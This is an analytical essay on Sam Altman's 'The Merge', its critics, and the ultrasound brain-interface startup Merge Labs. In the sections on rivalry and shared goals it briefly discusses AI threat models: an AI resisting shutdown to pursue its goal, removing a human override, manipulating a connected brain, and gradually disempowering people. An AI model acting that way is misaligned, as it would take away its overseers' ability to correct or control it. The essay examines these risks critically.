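# Sam Altman's essay "The Merge" and Merge Labs: a bet on merging humans with AI

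## What Altman meant by a merge

In his short December 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman argued that humans and machines had already begun joining together and that this was probably humanity's best case. In 2025 the press reported that he was helping to start Merge Labs, a company that aims to link brains to computers. OpenAI, the AI company he runs, announced in January 2026 that it had invested. The name Merge Labs uses the essay's central word, "merge", which Altman had left undefined.

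In 2017 Altman was better known as an investor than as an AI executive. Y Combinator, which funds young startups, had introduced him in *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016) as its president and as co-chairman of OpenAI. OpenAI was then a nonprofit research lab, which Altman had co-founded in 2015 and would lead as chief executive from 2019. He wrote about people befriending chatbots five years before the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that made the lab famous.

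The essay relies on a few ideas that were already common in Silicon Valley. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. The singularity is the point at which machines improve so fast that nobody can usefully predict what comes next. Some writers expect humans to merge with machines as part of this change. The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularised the term "singularity" in a 2005 book. He expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and humans and computers to merge around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). A brain-computer interface (BCI) measures brain activity and turns it into commands for a computer or another device. Some BCIs also send signals to the brain to alter its activity.

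### The essay

Altman begins by saying that people in Silicon Valley like to guess when humans and machines will merge or, failing that, when AI or a genetically enhanced species will overtake humans. Most guesses fall between 2025 and 2075. He thinks people have stopped saying "singularity" partly because the prospect now feels uncomfortably real, and partly because the word suggests a single moment, while he expects a gradual process. He adds that gradual processes are hard to notice, and claims that the merge started some years ago.

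Altman's evidence is everyday technology. He writes that phones control people and tell them what to do and when, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think. He adds that no one person understands the algorithms behind these products any longer, and that they optimize for their makers' goals in ways no human could have worked out. He says he was badly addicted to the internet before he made a real effort to stop, and in a footnote he compares the capture of attention to a sugar epidemic. This is honest testimony from one heavy user, but it is weak support for verbs as strong as "control", "determine" and "decide". A feed that spoils someone's evening has influenced how she feels, which is much less than determining it.

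Altman then describes what he calls co-evolution. AI changes people, people improve the AI and build more computing power to run it on, and the AI helps design better chips. He thinks probably nobody can stop this, because science eventually achieves whatever physics permits. Unless humanity destroys itself first, he expects superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces to arrive. He considers it arrogant to doubt this, and suggests that an AI may one day find the gap between humans and bonobos barely worth discussing.

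He then names the forms a merge could take, and adds in passing that a merge is the best case because two species that both want to dominate will fight. He writes that humans will be the first species to design its own descendants. They can serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, or they can work out what a successful merge looks like. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. He expects this to happen sooner than most people do, because computing hardware and the number of people working on AI are both growing exponentially.

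The essay closes with a call for worldwide coordination, which Altman says is slow to arrange. He does not say what countries should coordinate on. If the process is unstoppable, they could at most steer it, and he does not suggest a direction.

### Four senses of the word

In these few paragraphs, Altman calls at least four different things merging: influence by algorithms, friendship with a chatbot, electrodes in the brain, and the design of humanity's descendants. They have little in common, so a test of what counts as a merge is useful. Altman supplies half of one when he says he wants "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". A merge in his hopeful sense therefore needs shared goals. It also needs closeness, in that the person relies on the machine so deeply that she would lose some ability of her own without it.

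A woman might open a video feed for five minutes before bed and still be scrolling at one in the morning. The feed has plenty of power over her, but it is designed to increase her viewing time, and she wanted to sleep. Altman came to the same verdict in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), where he gave social media feeds as his example of misaligned AI, meaning AI that works towards something other than what people want over the long term. He wrote that feeds are superb at keeping people scrolling because they exploit something in the brain that overrides longer-term preferences. In 2017, he had offered feeds as a sign of the merge. One can still say that the merge began with them if merging just means that machines shape people, but a merge in that sense is nothing to be hopeful about.

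A man who tells a chatbot about his marriage every evening, and mostly follows its advice, is a harder case. The exchange runs both ways, and the chatbot may well serve his ends. Users can also become strongly attached to a chatbot. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and cut off access to its predecessor, GPT-4o. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, the change set off the largest user backlash in the company's history, and OpenAI brought the old model back. Altman told reporters that only a very small percentage of users had such parasocial relationships (one-sided emotional bonds), and that he himself had felt "not an ounce" of grief.

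The philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of Altman, has said both that habits like the man's amount to a merge and that they don't. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, counts chatbot companions and outsourced homework as early stages of merging, arguing that students who hand their thinking to AI make it part of their own minds and might experience its loss as a kind of reversible brain damage. Yet in Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, Torres denies that people who have intimate relationships with AI have merged with anything. The answers differ because the first treats dependence as a merge while the second requires something nearer to bodily or mental union, and the man with the chatbot can meet one standard without meeting the other.

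Even on the dependence standard, the evidence is thin. Torres asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of anyone in the class who had used a chatbot to generate an entire assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. That shows the practice is well known, but not that the students could no longer write the assignment themselves. A student who can write an essay but would rather not has lost nothing yet. Torres also cites a survey in which 72 percent of American teenagers use AI for companionship, but that figure doesn't measure how deeply they rely on it. By this standard, the man who confides in a chatbot counts as merging to the extent that he can no longer think his marriage through without it. Even then, he shares his "team" with a company that can withdraw the chatbot overnight.

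Electrodes already connect some people's brains to computers. An accident in 2016 paralysed Noland Arbaugh from the neck down, and for eight years he worked a computer with a stick held in his mouth. In January 2024 he became the first person to receive an implant from Neuralink, Elon Musk's BCI company. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. The electrodes pick up signals from nearby neurons, and the device sends them wirelessly to a computer. Arbaugh moves the cursor by thinking of where it should go, which lets him browse the web and play chess.

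Arbaugh's implant plainly joins body and machine, and if it failed he would lose an ability he values. In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine cover story, the journalist Ashlee Vance goes further and describes AI as "fused right into his brain". That overstates what the device does, by Vance's own account of it. The implant mostly transmits where Arbaugh wants a cursor to go, and the software at the other end can be an ordinary chess program. A cursor has no goals that could conflict with his. Arbaugh has merged with a tool, and the same hardware would create a merge in Altman's sense only if it connected him to a capable AI and much more information passed between them.

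No living person is an example of designing descendants. The closest case is someone who arranges to have his brain preserved at death so that engineers can one day run a copy of it as software. Altman has signed up for this with a startup called Nectome, according to Truthdig. Philosophers have long disputed whether such a copy would be the same person, but the original brain would be dead, and it is hard to see what would have merged with what. An AI lab also designs a descendant, in Altman's terms, each time it trains a more capable model, but this does not merge its staff with AI. Designing descendants is better read as the setting for the merge. Humans will make their successors either way, and a "successful merge" is the outcome in which humans are among those successors.

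Torres thinks Altman meant uploading all along. Torres argues that humans and a superintelligence cannot both dominate, that the superintelligence cannot become a biological human, and that humans must therefore become digital to be on the same team. Altman gave this reading some support in 2016, when he told The New Yorker that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge was uploading brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. But that phrase implies there are other versions, and in the essay he names two much milder ones and never mentions uploading. Humans and a superintelligence could also be on the same team without having the same kind of body. The record shows little more than that Altman found the extreme version attractive.

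### Hudson's reply

Alex Hudson responded to the essay on his blog the day it appeared, 7 December 2017. His first complaint was that Altman had replaced the traditional singularity with a different idea. In the traditional version, machines eventually improve so fast that prediction becomes pointless. In Altman's merge, human intelligence accelerates along with the machines', which assumes that the machines will want to bring people with them. Hudson is right that the two differ, because a singularity could leave humans behind entirely, one of the outcomes Altman hoped a merge would avoid.

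Hudson also denied that any merge had begun. Polarisation and distrust of experts had been building for a long time, he argued, and television had contributed. Using a technology, or even deferring to it, is not a sign of merging either. A laser measures a gap better than a tape does, but it is still just a tool, and if using tools counted as merging, crows would be merging too. Many adults trust a calculator to do sums they could not do by hand, so if dependence counted as merging, the merge would be decades old and unremarkable.

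The signs Hudson proposed to watch for instead are less convincing. He wanted to see technical progress with humans out of the loop: AI that discovers new materials, software that makes itself run faster, machines that devise their own manufacturing methods. These are good signs of a singularity, but they suggest the opposite of a merge, because the machines would be doing the work without people. When Hudson was writing, he could say that AI had little to contribute to writing software. By June 2025 Altman was writing that AI agents had changed programming for good and that using AI to speed up AI research was a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI. The kind of evidence Hudson wanted has been accumulating, but it doesn't show whether people and machines are becoming one team.

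### The word since 2025

"The Gentle Singularity" is Altman's fullest return to the theme. He kept the gradualism of 2017 and made it the main point, writing that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly." Each new wonder, he argued, becomes routine and then expected. He still didn't define a merge, but he was more specific about hardware. He imagined that "true high-bandwidth" BCIs, which would carry far more information per second than today's, might follow within a year of a breakthrough in materials science.

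The more important change is in who merges. In the 2017 essay, humanity would either merge or fade away. In 2025, Altman expected many people to go on living much as before while "at least some people" would decide to plug in. This is a more comfortable picture, and it makes merging sound like a consumer choice, but it leaves open what happens to those who decline.

At a dinner with reporters in August 2025, Altman called neural interfaces a "cool idea", as Futurism reported, and Fortune (2025) listed them among his ambitions alongside trillions of dollars of data centres. He ruled out surgery for himself, saying he "would definitely not sew something to my brain", according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech*. He wanted to "think something and have ChatGPT respond to it", perhaps with a "read-only" device. Buntz (2025), in *Altman’s rumored brain interface startup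 chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams*, reports the same wish from the same dinner. Futurism's *Safe and Ultrasound* places the remarks at a talk in July, probably by mistake, and adds that Altman refused an implant because it would kill neurons.

None of this contradicts the essay, where electrodes were only one possibility, but it is much less than the essay described. A read-only device senses brain activity without altering it, so it would spare the person the typing, but ChatGPT's answer would still have to reach them through a screen or a speaker. Hudson would surely have called that a tool, and by the test of closeness and shared ends, it adds little to what a devoted ChatGPT user already has.

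Altman has meanwhile become less precise about when the singularity happens. "We are now, like, in the singularity", he said on a podcast in July 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. On another podcast, released on 6 December 2026, he said humanity was only "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. If the change is gradual, there may be no fact about which remark was right, or about whether the merge was already a few years in, as he once claimed. He then said on the December podcast that he wanted governments to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people. This fits less easily with the 2017 essay, in which he thought that probably nobody could stop any of this.

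## The argument that merging is the best case

Altman did not write his 2017 essay as a formal argument, but it contains one:

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, people will build superhuman AI.
2. Two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict.
3. A merge turns them into one team whose members care about each other.
4. Without a merge, humans serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away.
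5. So a merge is probably the best case.

The argument involves two separate dangers: humans and AI could come into conflict, or humans could simply stop mattering. In 2016 Altman had mentioned only the first. He told The New Yorker, in an interview that Truthdig quotes, that without a merge either people enslave the AI or it enslaves them. The essay adds the second danger, which a merge might do nothing to prevent even if it prevented conflict.

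### Is superhuman AI inevitable?

Altman bases his first premise on the rule that science eventually achieves whatever physics permits. As far as anyone knows, physics permits cloning a human being. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but thirty years later nobody has credibly presented a cloned person. Altman could answer that thirty years is not "eventually", but then no amount of waiting would count against his rule. The rule also wouldn't help answer the practical question of whether superhuman AI will arrive this decade or in a century.

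Incentives make a better case for the premise. There is little money in cloning people, whereas a company with better AI can sell it immediately. In *Humanity's Next Leap*, a defence of the merge published in Hyperdimensional in early 2024, the AI policy writer Dean Ball adds that a hard limit on AI would be difficult to enforce. Because anyone can copy software for free, he argues, governments would have to be ready to use force anywhere in the world, put every AI data centre under a global authority, or destroy them all. Ball suspects that humanity will accept the risks of AI instead. He may well be right, but his argument shows that stopping AI would be difficult and frightening, not that it would be impossible.

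James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, argues that talk of inevitability is itself harmful, because people who accept human-level AI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. His Noema essay, quoted in Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?*, also notes that the people who predict it most loudly are the ones building it. That is a reason to discount the forecasts of AI executives, including the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, who Torres reports all expect superintelligence within five years. Their forecasts could still be right, and the argument from incentives does not depend on them.

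The premise is also hard to reconcile with Altman's own call for worldwide coordination. To enforce an agreement on which AI systems may connect to a brain and who may refuse, governments would need to know who was training powerful systems and be able to shut down the ones that broke the rules. Governments with those powers could also delay superhuman AI. Altman might reply that countries are more willing to steer a technology than to give it up, because everyone can still gain from a technology that is steered. That is plausible, but it only shows that people will probably choose to build superhuman AI, which is a weaker claim than that nobody can stop it.

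### Does an AI have to be a rival?

As worded, the premise about conflict is close to a truism, because two parties who want something only one of them can have will clash. The assumption that an AI would want to be dominant at all is doubtful.

Humans descend from animals that competed for food and mates, but AI systems do not. *The Selfish Machine* argues that people with foresight select which systems survive and can select for docility and obedience, so even a ruthless market need not produce selfish machines. The paper does concede to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they went feral, reproducing without human supervision.

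A good reply on Altman's side is that an AI might seek control without valuing it, because control is useful for almost any goal. A system whose only goal was to run a shipping company would have reason to acquire money and computing power, and to stop people from switching it off, since it could ship nothing afterwards. This is a serious worry about badly chosen goals, but it doesn't show that humans and AI must fight because they are different species, and an AI with well-chosen goals would not be a rival.

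AI could also displace people without being hostile to them. Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), describe an economy in which the share of income that goes to human labour falls towards zero. People might still live well on investments or government payments, and GDP might boom. But AI systems would make more and more of the decisions, until almost all economic activity went into projects such as building vast computing infrastructure for purposes no human cares about. Beren (2023), in *Composable latent spaces BCIs modular minds*, expects something similar if AI progress is slow, with machines taking over mental work as engines took over physical work, and humanity dwindling because it cannot compete.

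These accounts share a weakness with Altman's. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that theories of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If that assumption holds, Altman can drop the clash of species and argue only that humans will fade, though his remedy then fits less well. Goodwill between teammates can prevent a war, but it may not prevent a gradual decline, since a firm can go bankrupt even when its staff are devoted to each other.

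### Why would joining create shared goals?

Altman doesn't explain how a merge would produce a team. One of the few attempts to explain it comes from a recent graduate working in tech who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Strad. Strad loses sleep over AI and describes the idea of a merge as a small comfort. Strad reasons that an AI anchored in a person's thoughts and desires would have motives more firmly tied to that person's than if engineers had programmed human values into a separate machine. Human nature might then last longer. Because the process would be gradual, people might also feel that they were gaining abilities rather than being replaced. Strad acknowledges gaps in the argument, asking whether a connection to a superintelligence would give anyone control of it.

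But parts of one mind can want different things, as Altman's struggle with his internet addiction shows. In 2017 the writer Tim Urban set out Elon Musk's more developed version of Strad's idea. The brain already combines a limbic system, which handles drives such as hunger, with a cortex that does the planning, and a person experiences both as "me". Musk expects AI to become a third layer that also feels like "me". In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav replies that the limbic system is not an optimizer with its own goals and more intelligence than the cortex. A superintelligence might be, and an AI could feel like part of someone while steering her.

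niplav looked for a written explanation of how merging would make AI safe, found none, and tried to supply some. In the most straightforward version, the AI presents possible outcomes, the person's brain signals how good each one seems, and the AI works towards the outcomes that score highest. Unfortunately the brain probably has no clean separation between what a person ultimately values and her habits or passing wants. A smoker's brain might rate a cigarette very highly on the day he means to quit. Another version lets the person override the AI's actions. An AI with different aims would then have a strong reason to remove the override, and perhaps the person with it.

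A two-way connection also exposes the brain to direct manipulation. niplav notes that people have long practice at resisting manipulation through speech, but that the brain did not evolve to withstand an attack on its neurons. A device that only reads the brain avoids most of this danger. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, wrote in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (2023) that nobody should give an AI they don't trust access to their brain, while an AI that is trying to help will understand them perfectly well through speech.

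This is a serious problem for Altman's third premise. If the AI already cares about people, they can be on the same team without a merge, and if it doesn't, a merge gives it access to their brains. Brain interfaces could still help people make AI trustworthy. niplav suggests they might let someone follow an AI's reasoning in real time and catch undesirable thoughts. Shulman imagines American and Chinese leaders using them to prove they are telling the truth about an AI treaty. In both cases the interface helps people create the shared goals, whereas Altman needed the merge itself to create them.

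### The human as the slow part

Even if the goals do match, the merged pair still has to compete with AI that has no human attached. niplav observes that the AI limits what the pair can do while it is weaker than people, but the human becomes the limit once the AI overtakes them.

A merged pair might take ten hours to do a job, nine for the machine's share and one for the person's. If the machine becomes a hundred times faster, its share drops to about five and a half minutes, but the person still needs her hour, so the job takes about sixty-five minutes. A rival system that has had the same speed-up and can also do the person's share finishes in about six. No further improvement to the machine will get the merged pair below an hour, so an employer who cares only about speed will stop hiring merged people.

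Shulman thinks this would happen quickly. He wrote that the available enhancements would let people keep up with advanced AI for a few weeks or months at most. After that, the AI would have improved so much, and the brain so little, that a human-AI cyborg would basically be an AI system. In his view the limit is how fast people think, so a faster connection would not remove it. Anthony Aguirre said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that if he ran a thousand times faster than you, you could not control him. Even if he wanted to obey, he said, he would wait hours or days for each piece of feedback. At that speed, a one-minute delay for you would be nearly seventeen hours for him.

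The hope of keeping up is still popular. Olson (2026), in *Boosting Your Brain With a Chip Carries a Price*, reports that Musk gives it as a reason for making more Neuralink implants. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a more careful version. According to ForkLog, he sees controlled interaction between people and machines as the most natural route to a superintelligent future in which people have real influence and are not just pets. The aim is attractive, but cutting the delay between brain and machine to milliseconds does not help much if the person then needs a minute to think.

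One way to keep slow humans in the system is to speed them up. Shulman considers brain emulation, or uploading, far more powerful than a brain interface, because people could copy an emulation, run it faster and gradually enhance it. Competition would therefore push a merge towards uploading. The other way is to protect humans by law. Courts, for example, still use juries even though juries are slow. But a law that reserved certain decisions for people would protect them whether or not they had merged.

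Neither solution is secure if competition has no limits. *The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes futures in which unchecked evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. Bostrom argues that, under certain conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this. On that view, Altman's call for coordination matters more than the merge.

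### Other ways it could go

Altman offers a choice between fading and a successful merge, but he leaves out other possibilities. A superhuman AI could remain separate from people and still look after them. AI could also stay a tool, with people deciding what to use it for. When Altman spoke in 2016 of humans enslaving AI, he assumed the AI would have wishes of its own, but a very capable machine might have none. In a May 2026 post quoted by Torres, he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to elevate people, not entities to replace them. If that is possible, people have an option that the essay omits.

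Defenders of the merge doubt that AI can stay a tool. *AI as IA* (2025) predicts that the case for fusing with AI will grow as it makes people obsolete in their work and even in moral deliberation. The paper also expects more mundane uses of AI to remain for some time, because the technical obstacles to fusing are large. *We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that human-level AI seems inevitable, that unenhanced people will soon lose control of it, and that any success in giving it human values would be unstable. It adds that even if people did keep control, the worst of them would do terrible things with it. The post concludes that only people who have become superintelligent themselves can have a good future.

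The post estimates that the necessary upgrades are about fifteen years away and that humans will lose control in about six. One commenter gave the fifteen-year estimate a probability of essentially zero. Another, who had left a neuroscience PhD for machine learning and later moved into AI safety, thought substantial enhancement was 50 to 75 years off and had turned to buying time. The post says people must stay in control for longer if the upgrades are to arrive first, so the plan depends on slowing AI down. But Altman's first premise is that probably nobody can do this. Slowing AI down would also give people more time to make it safe without merging.

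### Extinction under another name

Torres objects to the merge on different grounds, arguing that it would itself be human extinction. Torres wrote both of the 2026 essays that make this charge, for Truthdig in April and The Nation in July, so this is one critic's argument. In Torres's view, people who become software will be a new species, the same kind of thing as the AI, so merging to avoid extinction would still end humanity. Torres expects that those who refuse to merge, or whom the owners of the computers turn away, will be enslaved and then eliminated. Torres calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist", someone who thinks posthumans should replace humanity.

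Some of the evidence fits. The essay discusses designing humanity's descendants and never says that people as they are now will carry on. Altman also told The New Yorker in 2026 that winning means people "crazy uplevel", which suggests he is not content with human nature. But he added that he wanted the science-fiction future to come true "for all of us", and a person can gain abilities without becoming software. The milder forms of merging that the essay names would also leave people as flesh and blood, and a man with an implant could still have children in the ordinary way.

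Torres also misreads Altman's prediction about enslavement. In 2016 Altman predicted that without a merge, either AI would enslave humans or humans would enslave AI. Torres turns this into a prediction about people who decline a merge that others accept, then says that this is the best case by Altman's own account. The essay presents humanity fading away as the outcome to avoid.

Torres's milder label, "extinction neutralism", fits the essay better than "pro-extinctionism". In a passage quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025), Torres uses it for the view that it doesn't much matter whether our species survives once posthumans exist. Nothing in the essay suggests that Altman wants to be rid of biological humans, though he shows little concern about whether they last. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* argues that Torres rarely separates what people believe from the premises of the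 conversations they are having, a criticism that seems fair here. Torres's better objection is that the essay ignores who will be able to merge and what will happen to everyone else.

### Ball's defence

Ball supports the merge and shares that last worry. He begins with writing, which changed how people think, as AI may do too. Before writing, he suggests, nobody could look at a thought or follow a long chain of causes. He imagines everyone commanding the equivalent of a ten-person company of AI workers, then a hundred, then a thousand. For him, the hard question is how people will keep up with a world where so much is happening, whether or not AI is hostile. He thinks augmenting the brain is probably the only way.

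This is a better starting point than Altman's, because it doesn't depend on AI being a rival. It is also more modest, since Ball focuses on devices that need no surgery, such as earphones that might one day read the brain's electrical signals, and accepts that a better user interface might be enough. He expects both humans and AI to benefit, because an AI that could read brain activity might use knowledge that people have but can't write down. He admits that nobody knows whether any of this would let humans keep pace, but argues that they may lose their primacy if they don't try.

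The comparison with writing fails on an important point, however. A notebook does nothing until its owner uses it, and it can't come to think faster than its owner, as an AI could. Writing therefore made people more capable without making them the slow part of any process.

Ball's account of liberty also has a problem, which he recognises. He wants individuals to decide whether and how to merge, with little government interference. But he expects those who merge to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so", and says this worries him most. A clerk who must choose between a headset and unemployment has little liberty. Ball accepts that in the long term government will probably have to protect people who opt out. This would give a big job to a state whose judgement he distrusts, and he does not say how it could protect them without holding back the people who merge.

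### Which premises carry the conclusion

Altman's argument doesn't need a conflict between species, since people could lose their place through competition alone. It does need superhuman AI to be likely, which is reasonable, but it doesn't require that nobody can stop it. The argument depends mostly on the claims that a merge would make the human and the AI a team and that humans will fade without one. Both are weak. The first is weaker, because Altman gives no reason why connecting a person to an AI would make the AI care about her. A merge could still be the best case if the AI already cared about people and something prevented competition from eliminating the human part. But under those conditions, people who never merged might do well too.

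## Merge Labs: what it is building and who pays for it

When the founders of Merge Labs introduced the company, they talked about connecting people to AI but said little about whether the AI would care about those people. They describe a brain-computer interface (BCI) that would read far more of the brain than today's implants, without pushing electrodes into it. Nobody has built such a device yet.

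### From rumour to launch

The first reports about Merge Labs appeared on 12 August 2025. The Financial Times wrote that Altman would start the company with Alex Blania, who runs the identity project World, at a valuation of $850 million, with most of the new money expected from OpenAI. *OpenAI mulls investing in brain implant startup to rival Musk's Neuralink* (2025) says The Information reported that the company was in early talks to raise $250 million. Altman would be a co-founder but was not expected to run the company day to day or invest his own money, according to Gao and Wang's *Altman backs Merge Labs to take on Musk's Neuralink*. In October The Verge reported that Altman had recruited Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech engineer known for his work with ultrasound.

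The plan predates the reports. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, the fullest account of the company, describes how Altman, Blania and their colleague Sandro Herbig questioned BCI experts and neuroscientists and decided that no existing approach would achieve what they wanted. Around September 2024, the article's writer introduced Altman to Sumner Norman, who had co-founded Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit that builds ultrasound BCIs, with Tyson Aflalo. The article is favorable to the company, as one might expect from a writer who helped bring the founders together, but it makes clear how much they still have to invent.

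Merge Labs launched on 15 January 2026 with $252 million in funding. Its six co-founders are three scientists, Shapiro, Norman and Aflalo, and three entrepreneurs, Altman, Blania and Herbig. The investors include OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, who co-founded the video game company Valve and has his own brain technology company. Neuralink was the only major BCI company that had ever raised more in one round, according to Swetlitz's Bloomberg report, *Sam Altman’s Merge raises $367m to link brains and computers*. At the time, Merge had fewer than 50 employees and no chief executive. It plans to make medical products before selling anything to the general public.

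Merge Labs appears to have announced no human trial, experimental result or further funding since its launch. Its undated hiring page describes interfaces that connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes", which fits what the founders said in January.

### OpenAI's money and Altman's two roles

OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) confirms that OpenAI joined the funding round and will work with Merge on AI models for scientific research. It lists Altman as a co-founder "in a personal capacity." An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI was the largest investor and that Bain Capital led the round. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* notes that the amount OpenAI invested is unknown. Merge did not disclose its valuation, so the $850 million figure comes from reports made while the deal was still under discussion. If that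 valuation held and included the new money, the investors own about 30 percent of the company.

Altman helped found a company that then took money from the company he runs. The usual worry about such a deal is that the executive will profit from it. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), drawing on a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Altman holds no equity in Merge. Oninvest's *Some OpenAI shareholders ponder replacing Altman ahead of IPO* attributes the statement to his spokesman. The statement is a stronger assurance than the reports of August 2025 gave, since founders often receive shares without paying for them. If Altman holds no equity and that doesn't change, he gains nothing directly when Merge's value rises.

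Altman could still favour Merge for other reasons. He sits on its board, he has wanted a device like this for years, and it competes with a company owned by Musk, with whom he has a bitter feud. The spokesperson also told Bloomberg that Altman could keep his board seat if he left OpenAI, so OpenAI can't count on him to represent it there. OpenAI has only the right to send an observer, and at launch it had not picked one. Merge told Bloomberg that its board consisted of Altman and four other co-founders. If so, one of the six co-founders OpenAI names is not on the board, and OpenAI, the largest investor, has no vote on it.

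It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's directors reviewed the deal without Altman, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a review. After the board fired and then rehired Altman in 2023, new directors tightened the rules on conflicts of interest and set up an audit committee, but according to Business Today OpenAI never published the details. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked OpenAI for those policies and for all documents about the audit committee. Its letter does not name Merge, and its main example is Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman has a large stake.

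The Helion case shows how little a recusal may cover. Altman testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had recused himself from "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", GeekWire reported. But Altman himself had proposed that OpenAI put roughly $500 million into Helion, and some employees avoided the internal channel for discussing the idea because they feared their messages would end up in court. OpenAI was able to refuse him and turned the investment down, though it later agreed to a deal that lets it buy Helion's power. Altman's conflict is milder with Merge because he has no shares in it, but outsiders can't tell who proposed the investment, who approved it or what OpenAI got in return. OpenAI could answer most of these questions by publishing a page of facts.

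### From electrodes to sound

When a neuron fires, it produces an electrical pulse that fades into the background within a fraction of a millimetre, so an electrode picks up only the neurons next to it. Surgeons can reach more of the brain by inserting more electrodes or pushing them deeper, but this damages tissue, and the scars weaken the signal over time. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that even 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 percent of the brain. Aleph has an interest in a low estimate because it is developing an ultrasound alternative, but nobody doubts that the fraction is tiny. Recording that fraction is enough to move a cursor, because the signals for moving a hand are concentrated in one region, but it would not be enough to follow a train of thought that involves many regions at once.

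Sensors outside the head cover the whole brain, but electric and magnetic fields spread out on their way to the scalp, so the picture is blurred even with more sensors.

Functional ultrasound measures brain activity indirectly, by tracking blood flow. The device sends pulses of sound into the brain, red blood cells scatter them, and a computer uses the echoes to map where blood is flowing. Neurons receive more blood when they are more active, so if the flow in one spot increases, the neurons there have probably become more active. Norman told Core Memory that ultrasound can reach most or all of the brain while still showing details a tenth of a millimetre across.

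A neuron fires in about a thousandth of a second, but the blood supply takes a second or more to respond, so someone who thought "yes" and then "no" within the same second would leave a single blurred response. A spot a tenth of a millimetre across also contains dozens of neurons, which may be doing different things.

Merge hopes to avoid relying on blood flow by using reporter proteins, which would sit inside neurons and make their activity visible to ultrasound. Biologists already use proteins that glow when a cell is active, but light does not travel far through tissue. Shapiro's laboratory has developed a version for ultrasound from gas vesicles, hollow protein shells that some microbes use to float. The shells show up clearly because gas scatters sound strongly. In a 2023 paper, *Ultrasonic reporters of calcium for deep tissue imaging of cellular signals*, his team altered the shells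 so that their echo grew stronger when they bound calcium, which rushes into a neuron as it fires. The team used them to image drug-triggered calcium signals in living animals. This shows that the principle works, though a drug response is far easier to detect than the quick, faint changes that accompany a thought. Merge has not said which proteins it will use.

Merge also has not said how it would get them into the brain. The neurons would probably have to make the protein themselves, which means giving them the gene for it, usually with a harmless virus. Core Memory presumes that Merge will use this kind of gene therapy, and adds that no current therapy spreads widely enough through the brain and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Doctors also have no easy way to remove a gene from millions of neurons. A patient who cannot speak might reasonably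 accept that, but it is much harder to justify for a healthy person who wants to type faster.

The last obstacle is bone, which absorbs and distorts ultrasound. Merge's first device might therefore sit on the dura, the membrane between the skull and the brain, and a fully external version might follow. Shapiro told Bloomberg that the goal is not to implant anything in the brain. A device on the dura would meet that goal, but a surgeon would still have to open the patient's skull, and Altman has ruled out surgery for himself.

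Shapiro says that ultrasound could alter brain activity as well as read it. Other laboratories are pursuing this with sonogenetics, a technique that uses proteins to make cells respond to sound. In April 2026 the Salk Institute (2026) announced up to $41.3 million from a US government health agency to turn the technique into a treatment. The award suggests that serious funders think ultrasound and gene delivery can work together in patients. Sonogenetics doesn't bring anyone closer to reading thoughts, because its proteins control cells but don't reveal what the cells are doing.

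### What the founders have shown so far

Before Merge existed, its scientific founders had used ultrasound to read brain activity in monkeys and people. Those experiments measured blood flow, without reporter proteins. In *Single-trial decoding of movement intentions using functional ultrasound neuroimaging* (2021), Norman, Shapiro and colleagues removed a small piece of skull from two monkeys and placed a probe over a region that helps plan movement. Each monkey saw a cue on the left or right, waited, and then looked or reached towards it. A program used images taken during the wait to predict the direction, and was right about 78 percent of the time for looking and 89 percent for reaching, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

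That analysis took place after the fact. Griggs, Norman and colleagues decoded movement plans in real time in *Decoding motor plans using a closed-loop ultrasonic brain–machine interface* (2023), in which two monkeys controlled a task by planning movements in up to eight directions. A decoder trained on one day's images also worked on later days, even months apart, without lengthy recalibration. This is an advantage over electrodes, whose signals tend to drift.

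The human evidence comes from one man. When surgeons repaired his skull after a brain injury, they fitted a plastic window that lets ultrasound through. Rabut, Norman and colleagues imaged his brain while he played a connect-the-dots video game and strummed a guitar (*Functional ultrasound imaging of human brain activity through an acoustically transparent cranial window*, 2024). They could map the regions involved and tell from the images whether he was playing or resting.

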